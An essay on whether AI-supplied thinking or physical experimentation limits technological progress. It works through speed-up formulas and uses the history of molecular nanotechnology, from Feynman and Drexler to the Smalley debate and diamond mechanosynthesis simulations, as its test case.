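# Is technological progress limited by thinking? Nanotechnology as the test case

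## What it means for thinking to limit technology

Developing a new technology takes both thinking and physical work. The thinking includes reading, forming hypotheses, designing parts, writing software and interpreting results. The physical work includes building things, measuring them and waiting for processes to finish. A technology is cognition-limited if it would advance much faster with more or better thinking and the same equipment, and experiment-limited if building, measuring and waiting set its pace however much thinking is available. The distinction now matters in practice because AI supplies a great deal of thinking, while a furnace or a mouse colony runs about as fast as before. The leading example in the dispute is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular machines to build products, including more such machines, to atomic specifications.

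In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". The idea is modeled on economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei rejected two extreme positions. One is that superior intelligence would solve almost every scientific and engineering task within days. The other is that a shortage of data and the slowness of society hold progress back so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

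### A testable question

The dispute becomes testable if we ask how much sooner a given technology would arrive with the same laboratories but faster, more plentiful or better thinking.

"Arrive" has to mean a first working version, because widespread use depends on many other things. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) gives the example of housing, which costs more than ever even though the technology for better homes has existed for decades. "The same laboratories" refers only to the equipment researchers start with. If clever researchers use it to build a better instrument, the time they save counts as a gain from thinking.

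*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, applies a version of this question to AI research, where most experiments are run on computers and computing power takes the place of the laboratory. It imagines three companies with the same total computing power. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers working for a year. The slow one has 800 researchers, none above today's median, working for a week. The automated one has 200,000 world-class researchers working for fifty years. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the ordinary company would progress at least ten times as fast as the slow one, and the automated company about twenty times as fast as the ordinary one.

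Anyone who thinks the slow company would be crippled must explain why an equal change in the other direction would help so little. The obvious explanation would be that AI research goes well only within a narrow range where labour and computing power are in balance and neither is the bottleneck. Water affects a wheat field in this way, since cutting it to a hundredth greatly reduces the yield while increasing it a hundredfold hardly raises it. Greenblatt doubts that the range for AI is so narrow, because the industry has raised its computing power more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years. That reply draws on the history of a single field with unusually quick experiments, and a chemist could fairly say that it does not apply to chemistry.

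### Faster, more numerous or better

The automated company improves on the ordinary one in three ways at once, with different effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, where superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the task of finding a fact on the internet to show the difference between adding speed and adding people. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

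Adding more workers helps when a job can be divided among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its output. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to find an improvement, install it, test it, and then repeat the process. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the team run many tests at once, but somebody has to build the simulator first. Some work will also be duplicated, as when two teams write the same blueprint. These limits matter for automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do the intellectual work of scientists and engineers without human help, because the easiest thing to do with such a system is to run more copies of it.

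Better thinking means reaching ideas that the existing researchers would keep missing even if there were more of them or they worked faster. Amodei's example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general editing tool. But the experiment showing that the system protects bacteria against viruses came only in 2007, so laboratory work accounts for part of the delay.

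### Where the time goes

Time on a project can be divided into thinking, building, measuring and waiting. Thinking covers reading, design, analysis and writing. Building is making samples and apparatus, and measuring is running tests on them. Waiting is time when nobody is working on the project, for example while cells grow, a part is in transit, or an application sits on an official's desk.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical 36-month project in which cognitive tasks take 24 months and physical tasks take 12, with 3 of the 12 fixed by biology. Speeding up only the cognitive tasks a hundredfold shortens the project to about 12 months, which makes it about three times faster overall.

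They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to break down projects they had led. The projects lasted six years on average, and 73% of that time went to cognitive tasks. That figure overstates the time spent thinking, because the category covers everything except running the experiments, including ethics approval, permits and publication. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another that found reviewers spend about six hours on each review. Nearly all of those 17 weeks are therefore waiting, which an author can't shorten by thinking faster.

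### The speed-up formula

The arithmetic behind such examples comes from computer architecture, where engineers know it as Amdahl's law. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, a November 2025 essay, applies it to science. Let the whole project take one unit of time, let f be the share of it spent thinking, and let thinking become k times faster. The physical share, 1 − f, stays as it was, and the thinking share shrinks to f/k. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

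S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose thinking becomes a thousand times faster, so k = 1,000. If half the project was thinking, the overall speedup S is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If nine-tenths was thinking, S is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 10. Raising k further barely increases S, which can never exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the project that was thinking.

Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where someone still has to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. Those shares would limit the speedup from AI to 10 times in mathematics and about 1.4 times in aviation. The many machine-made proofs of 2026 make the guess for mathematics look low.

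A tenfold ceiling does not by itself show that thinking was the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula with the roles reversed and again gets a ceiling of about ten. In its version, AI speeds up the 90% of scientific labour that is routine, including running assays and screening compounds, while the remaining 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time.

### When thinking replaces experiments

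The formula's weak point is its assumption that the physical work stays the same however good the thinking gets. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, illustrates this simple picture with a shopping trip and then disputes it. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts it to an hour and twelve minutes, most of it spent in the shop. But a researcher, unlike the shopper, can often reduce the remaining physical work by thinking better. Old observations may already contain the answer, making a test unnecessary. One experiment can address several questions if someone is willing to untangle the messy data afterwards. A researcher can also build a device that works whichever of ten guesses is true, without finding out which one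 is.

A second factor, r, captures this. Let r be the number of times by which better thinking cuts the physical part of the project:

S = 1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/k)

With f = 0.5 and r = 5, S is 1/(0.1 + 0.0005), or about 10 again. So a project that is half physical work speeds up about as much as one that is nine-tenths thinking, provided that good thinking removes four-fifths of the building, measuring and waiting. The following results assume that thinking is a thousand times faster.

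| Share of time spent thinking (f) | r = 1 | r = 5 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 48 | 345 |

So the dispute is largely about r. Two people can agree on every number in a project's calendar and still differ by a factor of fifty about how fast it could go. (Economists approach the same issue through the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input to research can replace another.)

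Some human practice suggests that r can be well above 1. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts software engineers, who release half-working programs and fix what breaks, with space probe designers, who can't do this and so think much harder before launch. Thinking does replace trials there, though probe designers also test their hardware at length on the ground, and their projects are not quick. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. Such labour might catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early, and make every experiment as informative as the best are today. Some researchers expected only a small effect from this. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster. This range mostly shows how little anyone knows about r, even in a field where the experiments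 are software.

When no existing record contains the needed facts, r stays close to 1. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an analysis from Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an experiment. But the simulation's reliability depends on earlier measurements, and "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Amodei makes a similar point about particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help only by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

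Some waiting also can't be shortened by better thinking, at least for a while. If a share w of the original time is fixed, S cannot exceed 1/w, whatever r and k are. In the 36-month example, the fixed 3 months are a twelfth of the total, so S cannot exceed 12. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate that thinking a hundred times faster, together with robots that do the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, would finish the project in 3.6 months, of which the fixed 3 months make up 83%. But w can also fall. Amodei expects such limits to constrain intelligence at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them later, for instance by developing a way to study in cell cultures what biologists once had to study in live animals. An estimate of r therefore needs a time horizon, because r can be low over the first year and high over ten years.

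Laboratories in 2026 seem to fit the simple formula better. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Easier thinking with r near 1 would produce such a backlog. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may over-represent frequent AI users. It also covers only today's tools and scientists, so it is weak evidence about how much laboratory work far better thinking could save.

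### Three claims under one name

"Thinking limits technology" can mean several things. The weak claim is that thinking is one important limit among others. Hardly anyone denies this. Even Duraisamy, who is trying to temper enthusiasm, guesses that AI could address about 30% of the problem in aviation.

The strong claim is that thinking is the main limit on technology almost everywhere. This requires a large r in most fields, including those with slow tests and poor data. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds that many AI forecasts rest on this claim. They assume that with enough extremely able workers, the world would have wildly better technology within a few years.

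Claims about particular fields are easier to check, but they point in different directions. A candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no work to verify, whereas Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Teslo holds that regulation and clinical trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI. Amodei thinks that the basic tools of biology, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope, could appear ten or more times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, partly because the same few people keep inventing them. Both can be right, since Teslo is describing the end of the research pipeline and Amodei the beginning. None of these claims transfers easily to the strong claim. Success in mathematics is almost no evidence about r, because mathematics has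 so little physical work to cut.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The proposal is to build with molecules roughly as a factory builds with parts. In a process called mechanosynthesis, a positioning device would press a molecular tool against the workpiece to make or break one particular chemical bond. The tool is a molecule designed to add atoms to a chosen site or remove them. A long series of these steps would produce an object with each atom in a specified place. Some of the objects could be more machines of the same kind, so the capacity to produce would itself grow. The nanomaterials now on sale, such as the zinc oxide particles in sunscreen and the carbon nanotubes in battery electrodes, are instead made by bulk chemical processes. The manufacturer controls the ingredients, temperature and time, but not the position of each atom, and gets enormous numbers of particles that vary in size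 and structure.

Molecular nanotechnology became the leading example because engineers used known physics to design components decades before any instrument could make them. To people who think reasoning is the bottleneck, it looks like a technology that could be built once someone has done the remaining thinking. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop it, or something equally exotic, within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI objects that people have thought hard about how capable such agents might be but very little about how difficult any specific technology is. It suggests asking how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs that match human abilities and work at human speed, and then with AIs a hundred times faster. Answering that requires an estimate of r for nanotechnology, which depends on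 how far calculation can replace the failed attempts chemists would otherwise have to make in the laboratory.

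## 1959 to 1992: designing molecular machines before anyone could build them

The idea of building with single atoms goes back to a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he said he saw nothing in the known laws of physics against moving matter atom by atom, whereas anti-gravity would require those laws to be wrong. He suggested starting with a set of remote-controlled hands a quarter of the normal size. These would build a quarter-size lathe, then hands a quarter of their own size, and so on. Each step would lose precision that someone had to restore before the next, so he called it "a very long and very difficult program".

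Feynman also thought that weak microscopes were holding biology back. Physicists liked to tell biologists to use more mathematics. He thought biologists could fairly reply that physicists should make the electron microscope a hundred times better, because biologists could then answer many of their basic questions just by looking.

### Proteins as machine parts

Eric Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, proposed building machines up from molecules instead of shrinking ordinary ones. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, pointed out that cells already build this way. By then biologists could put a synthetic gene into bacteria and make them produce a protein unknown in nature. Proteins with matching surfaces also stick together unaided, and a ribosome, the cell's own protein factory, reassembles itself in a test tube from more than 50 different proteins. Anyone who could design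 proteins could therefore use bacteria to make the parts of a machine, and much of the assembly would happen on its own.

The obvious obstacle was that a protein works only when its chain folds into the right shape, and chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler replied that designing a protein to fold predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not a chemist can foresee the result, and mutations erode any stability a protein doesn't need. An engineer can choose unusually stable and predictable sequences. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 usable ones. This makes it likely that good sequences exist but doesn't help anyone find them. To find them, Drexler relied on known techniques,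 such as placing electric charges and sulphur bridges at chosen points, and on making enough attempts that even a low success rate would build up a stock of working designs.

The argument bears on r, the factor by which better thinking cuts the physical work, because it proposes getting around a gap in knowledge by choosing a problem that doesn't depend on it. An early test went well, even though the prediction problem was still unsolved. In a 1988 note, Drexler reported that the chemist William DeGrado and colleagues had designed and made a small protein, alpha-4, with a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. Drexler had been right that protein design was possible, but that turned out to be a poor guide to how long it would take. Larger designs proved much harder. In a recent AI Prospects essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative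 nanotechnologies*, he describes forty years of "disappointing progress" before machine learning transformed protein design.

Drexler then moved from proteins to machines, matching the parts of ordinary machinery with molecules found in cells. Collagen serves as a cable, the rotating base of a bacterium's tail as a motor, and the pocket where an enzyme grips its target as a clamp. He argued that engineers could build a manipulator capable of mechanosynthesis from such parts. Ordinary chemists depend on molecules colliding in solution at the right angle, but a manipulator could select one bond among many identical ones by its position alone.

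Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact, densely bonded solids. These could work in a vacuum, at extreme temperatures and with molecular fragments too reactive to survive in water. He challenged sceptics to defend at least one of three claims: that protein design will always fail, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation.

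Living cells are good evidence against the first two objections. They are weaker evidence against the last, since no known organism uses proteins to assemble diamond-like machinery, and Drexler had to rely on the general range of organic chemistry instead. He also rejected the argument that evolution would have found such machines if they worked. The same reasoning would imply that wheels are useless and that nerves are faster than wires. Evolution can only reach designs that a series of small steps leads to. This answers the objection but doesn't supply the missing chemistry, and Drexler warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required.

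### Design-ahead

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought these ideas to a wide audience. It called the proposed machines assemblers and introduced design-ahead, in which engineers use established science to design products that only future tools could make. Progress is sudden when the tools arrive because the designs are already finished.

AI was part of the idea from the start. In *Space and Advanced Technology*, an article for space enthusiasts, Drexler (1984) described programs that already let engineers test a part on a screen before cutting metal. He was also impressed by EURISKO, computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program, which had designed the winning fleet in two national war-game tournaments. He expected such systems to reach a turning point after which engineering would go many times faster. They would speed up both the development of assemblers and the programming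 of what assemblers make.

A technology can arrive suddenly without arriving early. Suppose the tools need 20 years of laboratory work, designing the product takes 10, and fixing the prototypes takes 5. Done in sequence, the project takes 35 years. If engineers design the product while they wait for the tools, the project takes 25 years, and the product follows the tools by 5 years instead of 15. It would still take 25 years if an AI produced the whole design in an afternoon. Onlookers would see a burst of progress at the end, but the total time would have fallen by less than a third. Thinking could reduce it further only by shortening the 20 years of tool-building or the 5 years of repairs.

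Even the smaller gain requires engineers to know the physics well enough to find most mistakes on paper. Otherwise the repairs will grow as the designs pile up, since one wrong estimate can spoil hundreds of them. Engineers must also guess correctly what the tools will do. A plan for placing pairs of carbon atoms is of little use if the first tool that works places single silicon atoms. Drexler (2006) revised his own ideas in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, writing that further study had shown self-replicating assemblers to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that a desktop factory with fixed machinery would do better. Engineers who had spent the years after 1986 on detailed plans for free-standing assemblers would have had to discard many of them.

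Design-ahead also depends on a single general-purpose tool arriving at a recognisable moment. The economist Robin Hanson attacked this assumption in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson admires the physics in Drexler's work and thinks little of it is likely to be very wrong. But he argues that a wide range of intermediate abilities lies between present technology and full nanotechnology. If industry crosses that range steadily, each new tool will make a few more of the waiting designs possible, and nothing sudden will happen. Drexler's physical conclusions are equally consistent with a few more centuries of ordinary growth. Hanson guessed that the first 27 years after *Engines of Creation* had covered 10 to 30% of the distance. He gave no method for this figure, but his main point doesn't depend on it. He was wrong only in finding no argument for a sudden arrival,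 since Drexler had given one, based on AI, in a 1984 article. That article doesn't estimate how much laboratory work the AI would still need.

### The method of *Nanosystems*

Drexler worked out the proposal in engineering detail in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. His method, exploratory engineering, uses known physics to show what people could build with tools that do not yet exist. Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* reproduces the rules he later gave for it, which are to explore systems that current tools cannot build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer.

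According to the essay *Theoretical Applied Science*, the method does not extend to designing wormholes, because the theory is too new, or to forecasting the weather far ahead, because that requires a scientific breakthrough and not just better engineering.

An engineer who thinks this way allows for uncertainty with a generous margin. If estimates of the friction in a bearing differ by a factor of ten, the engineer assumes the highest and checks that the machine still works. This gives a lower limit on what is possible, and the best real device might look quite different. For example, Drexler designed a computer out of sliding molecular rods because he could analyse its motion with confidence, even though electronic devices would probably be faster.

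*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists Drexler's enormous claims, which include positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), more than a million operations per second from each device, and a kilogram of product in under three hours. After working through the early chapters, Rintamaki judged that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, though the machines might be slower and weaker than Drexler suggested. He also found only a handful of relevant published experiments.

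Most of *Nanosystems* concerns whether the finished machines would work. The last two chapters discuss how to build them, working backward from the final factory through the simpler systems that could build each stage, to proteins and the probe microscopes of the day. The argument that the machines would work does not depend on that route. Drexler and his co-authors wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, that the timetable was unpredictable because it depended on what people chose to work on.

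### How much a molecular arm would shake

Heat keeps every molecule in motion, and a common first objection was that a tiny arm would shake too much to hit one particular atom. This can be calculated. A part held in position behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. If it moves a distance x from its place, a force k_s·x pulls it back, where k_s is the stiffness. At temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½k_B·T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The average energy in a spring is also ½k_s·σ², where σ is the typical displacement. Setting the two equal gives

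σ = √(k_B·T / k_s)

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* uses the same classical formula. At room temperature (300 kelvin), k_B·T is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing this by a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which good probe microscopes already reach, gives 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres. The square root is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nm. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is more than seven times as long, at 0.154 nm.

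This gives a rough estimate of errors. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nm apart, so a tool aimed at one atom may react with the next if it strays more than 0.125 nm towards it. That distance is about six times σ, and the chance of the tool straying that far at any given moment is around 4 in 10 billion. The chance rises steeply as stiffness falls, to about 7 in a million at 5 newtons per metre and nearly 3 in 100 at 1 newton per metre. Joining parts end to end also reduces stiffness. An arm and a tool of 10 newtons per metre each have a combined stiffness of only 5, which is why Drexler and his followers wanted arms made of diamond-like material.

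So heat alone does not rule out atomic precision at room temperature, and a designer can use the formula to calculate how stiff the machine has to be. The chemistry could still fail, because even a perfectly aimed tool may not react, may pull off the wrong atom, or may cause the surface to rearrange. The chemist Richard Smalley later pressed objections like these. The formula also does not show how to build a stiff enough arm.

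### The record of exploratory engineering

Supporters of the method usually cite spaceflight. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains:

Δv = v_e · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v_e is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching an orbital speed of 8 kilometres per second with exhaust at 4 kilometres per second requires m₀/m₁ to be e², or about 7.4. Even ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up, propellant must make up 86% of the rocket's initial mass. This is very difficult but possible, and dropping empty stages makes it easier. In an extract printed in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler said that engineers understood the physics and could estimate the weight and strength of a large aluminium structure,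 but lacked the skills to build one. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after the equation.

The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard was also right about the principle but underestimated the work remaining. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his 1919 conclusion that only "certain necessary preliminary experiments" remained before a rocket could carry instruments to any height. Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, seven years later, rose about 12 metres. Engineers then spent decades working on cooling, pumps and guidance, much of that time at the test stand.

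The writer Arthur C. Clarke had a shorter wait. In 1945 he worked out that a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up would circle the Earth once a day and so appear motionless, and that three of them could relay radio signals to nearly the whole world. The first communication satellite with a one-day orbit flew in 1963. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined large, crewed stations, and the real satellites were small and automatic.

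Freitas and Merkle, two advocates of molecular manufacturing, add a case in which thinking may have been the bottleneck. By 1834 the mathematician Charles Babbage had detailed plans for the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer made of brass gears, but nobody ever built it. They argue that such a machine could have been made with electrical relays, which were common in telegraph offices by the 1850s. The engineer Konrad Zuse's programmable computer of 1941 used about 2,600 of them. If they are right, a programmable computer could have been built almost a century earlier if someone had thought of using relays. The argument has the benefit of hindsight, though, and someone in the 1850s would still have had to keep thousands of relays switching reliably and find a customer for the machine.

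All these examples share a weakness as evidence, which is that people remember them because the devices, or something like them, eventually worked. Feynman's shrinking hands are less often cited as a precedent. No law of physics forbids them, but nobody reached the atomic scale that way. Researchers at IBM got there directly with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which uses a tiny current between a probe and a surface to image single atoms, and can also move them. In work published in 1990, they used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM".

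A fair test of exploratory engineering would collect every design that met its standards in a given year, such as 1900 or 1950, and count how many worked once somebody seriously tried to build them. Even that would miss mistakes in the designs nobody tried. The known cases show that careful reasoning from mature physics can be right about a device decades early, but a success rate can't be calculated from them. The delays range from 18 years for Clarke to more than a century for Babbage.

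### From a working design to a way of making it

The proposed arm is about 100 nm long and contains a few million atoms. In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explained the remaining problem, which is that the natural tool for building such an arm is another one. He wrote that researchers could either build the first arm with an improved probe microscope or design a cruder one whose parts assemble themselves, and use it to make better ones.

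Either way, the builders would have to make far fewer mistakes than chemists do. A very good chemical reaction turns 99% of the ingredients into the desired product. At that rate, an arm of 4 million atoms placed one at a time would contain 40,000 errors. At the ribosome's rate of about one error in 10,000, it would still contain 400. Merkle wanted fewer than one in a billion. Cells approach that rate only when they copy DNA, and they need elaborate proofreading to do it. Drexler had pointed to proofreading in 1981, but it would require building another molecular device to catch the errors. If the building process made one error in 100,000 steps and the device missed one in 100,000 of those errors, only one step in 10 billion would leave an error.

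More thinking can narrow this gap. Freitas and Merkle describe design as a conversation in which experimenters say they can make components A and B but not C, and the designers then replace C. This works only if the experimenters know what they can make, and nobody had tried most of the reactions in *Nanosystems*. The calculation of thermal motion applies to a finished arm, and it would be just as correct if no sequence of reactions could produce one.

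## 2001 to 2015: the dispute over feasibility and the first laboratory attempts

The best-known attack on Drexler's proposal was about this missing chemistry. It came from Richard Smalley, a leading advocate of the US government's nanotechnology programme, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* appeared in Scientific American in September 2001, with a subtitle saying that Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would never arrive. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley had a political motive, because he feared that the programme would lose its funding after a widely read essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of the dangers of such machines.

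### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pictured a machine that builds with one atom at a time. When a bond forms, the neighbouring atoms also shift, so he thought the machine would have to hold all of them, each with its own finger. Because the fingers are made of atoms too, that many cannot fit around a site about a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom may bond to the finger holding it and not come off in the right place.

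Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003. It and the three letters that followed appear in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would press a whole reactive molecule against the workpiece, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would hold each of its atoms in place. Ordinary chemistry works without anyone holding each atom, so the fat fingers objection does not apply to the machines in *Nanosystems*. Smalley's confusion was partly understandable, though, because *Engines of Creation* used the term "universal assembler" in a section heading, as Drexler acknowledged in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). The book also said, however, that assemblers could not build everything.

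Smalley then argued that if the tool at the end of the arm resembled an enzyme, it would need water to work in and could make nothing that water destroys. He added that living things have never made a silicon crystal, steel or titanium. A dry version, he wrote, would require "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler pointed out that industry already makes diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes, some of them from reactive gases. Smalley overstated the need for water, since some natural proteins do part of their chemistry outside it. But a reactive gas deposits diamond all over a surface, which doesn't show that a tool could deposit it at one chosen site.

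Some of Smalley's questions were about engineering, such as how the machine would select the right tool, detect damaged tools and correct its mistakes. Drexler answered by describing a factory-like system with conveyors, computers and enough spare capacity to survive breakdowns. That is reasonable in outline, but it assumes that the individual reactions work.

Smalley questioned this in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, he wrote, but usually not the desired one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or choose another product, but Smalley had seen no convincing argument that the remaining reactions would make more than "a very, very short list". Drexler claimed a million or more operations per second, with the reliability of a computer switch, only for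 "suitably chosen reactants". In a letter, neither man could answer the chemical question of how many such reactants exist.

A few experiments had shown that the list had some entries. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back. These demonstrations were slow and involved only one or two molecules or atoms, and nobody had yet built a solid part that way.

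### The review of 2006

Two days after the letters appeared in print, a new US law called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules jostle in a fluid until they fit together. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out the study and reported its findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

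The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. However, self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a 0.1% chance of joining wrongly, an object with 1,000 parts has no errors 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts has none about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products would therefore need a more controlled method, so the committee also looked at Drexler's proposal.

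The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The calculations used accepted science, and the committee named no specific error in them. But many of the key ideas had no experimental demonstration, and showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets eventually flew, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison gave little indication of whether these systems would ever be built.

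The committee asked researchers to identify a few basic experimental steps on which the long-term goals depended, and to outline proof-of-principle studies that would be useful straight away. It also wanted research directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, but it did not specify particular reactions to try. It said funding should go to investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the abstract models.

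Supporters welcomed this. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* accurately presents the review as a call for experiments. But the committee also wrote that the theoretical arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy". It thought further calculations would persuade few people until somebody made experimental measurements.

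### Two carbon atoms on diamond

Freitas and Merkle had been trying to work out such a strategy since 2000, when both were at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. Their informal project grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had 25 participants in four countries by 2010. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a factory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would make diamond-like products from feedstocks such as natural gas. Building one would require mechanosynthesis on diamond, then computer-controlled assembly of parts, and then millions of assembly lines running in parallel. The Collaboration expected to have these three abilities by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030, if it got the funding it wanted.

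The basic operation was to place a dimer, a pair of bonded carbon atoms, on a diamond surface. The proposed tool consisted of small diamond-like carbon cages, with the dimer bridging two germanium atoms at the tip. To avoid Smalley's sticky finger problem, the tool had to hold the dimer weakly enough to leave it behind. The bonds also had to be under enough strain for the dimer to attach readily to the surface.

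In *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Merkle and Freitas (2003) calculated that pulling the dimer off the tool takes 8.79 electronvolts (eV) with silicon at the tip, 7.80 with germanium, 7.25 with tin and 6.15 with lead. Thermal energy at room temperature is typically only about 0.026 eV, so heat will not detach the dimer. They estimated that even with lead it would stay attached for about 10⁹⁰ seconds.

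Merkle and Freitas used density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing molecular energies, and expected a typical error of at most 0.14 eV. In a flask, an error of that size in a reaction barrier changes the predicted rate about 200-fold at room temperature, and can reverse the prediction of which product will dominate. They thought it would do little harm here because the tool meets the surface only at the chosen place and angle, which rules out most unwanted reactions. But a correctly positioned tool could still take the dimer away again, and the 2003 calculation couldn't be used to check for this because it modelled the tool without a surface.

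In 2004 Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues added the diamond surface to the calculations. Lowering the loaded tool until the dimer bonded to the surface released about 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the dimer behind took about 5 eV, which the arm could supply by pulling. But withdrawing the tool with the dimer still attached took less energy, because it only reversed the first step. In simulations of the withdrawal, the germanium tool failed to leave its dimer behind in four of five runs, and the silicon tool failed every time. The team considered this good enough for a demonstration but not for manufacturing. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools could fuse tip to tip, or that one could strip hydrogen from the other, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

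*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, a longer study two years later, reached a better result. The team moved the tool in small steps and simulated the atoms' motion at each one. The germanium tool now worked at up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool was controllable only at 80 kelvin, and the tin tool deposited its dimer but bent out of shape. The team also used the germanium tool to place a second dimer near the first and fit a third into the gap between them. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 processor hours, or over 11 years on a single processor.

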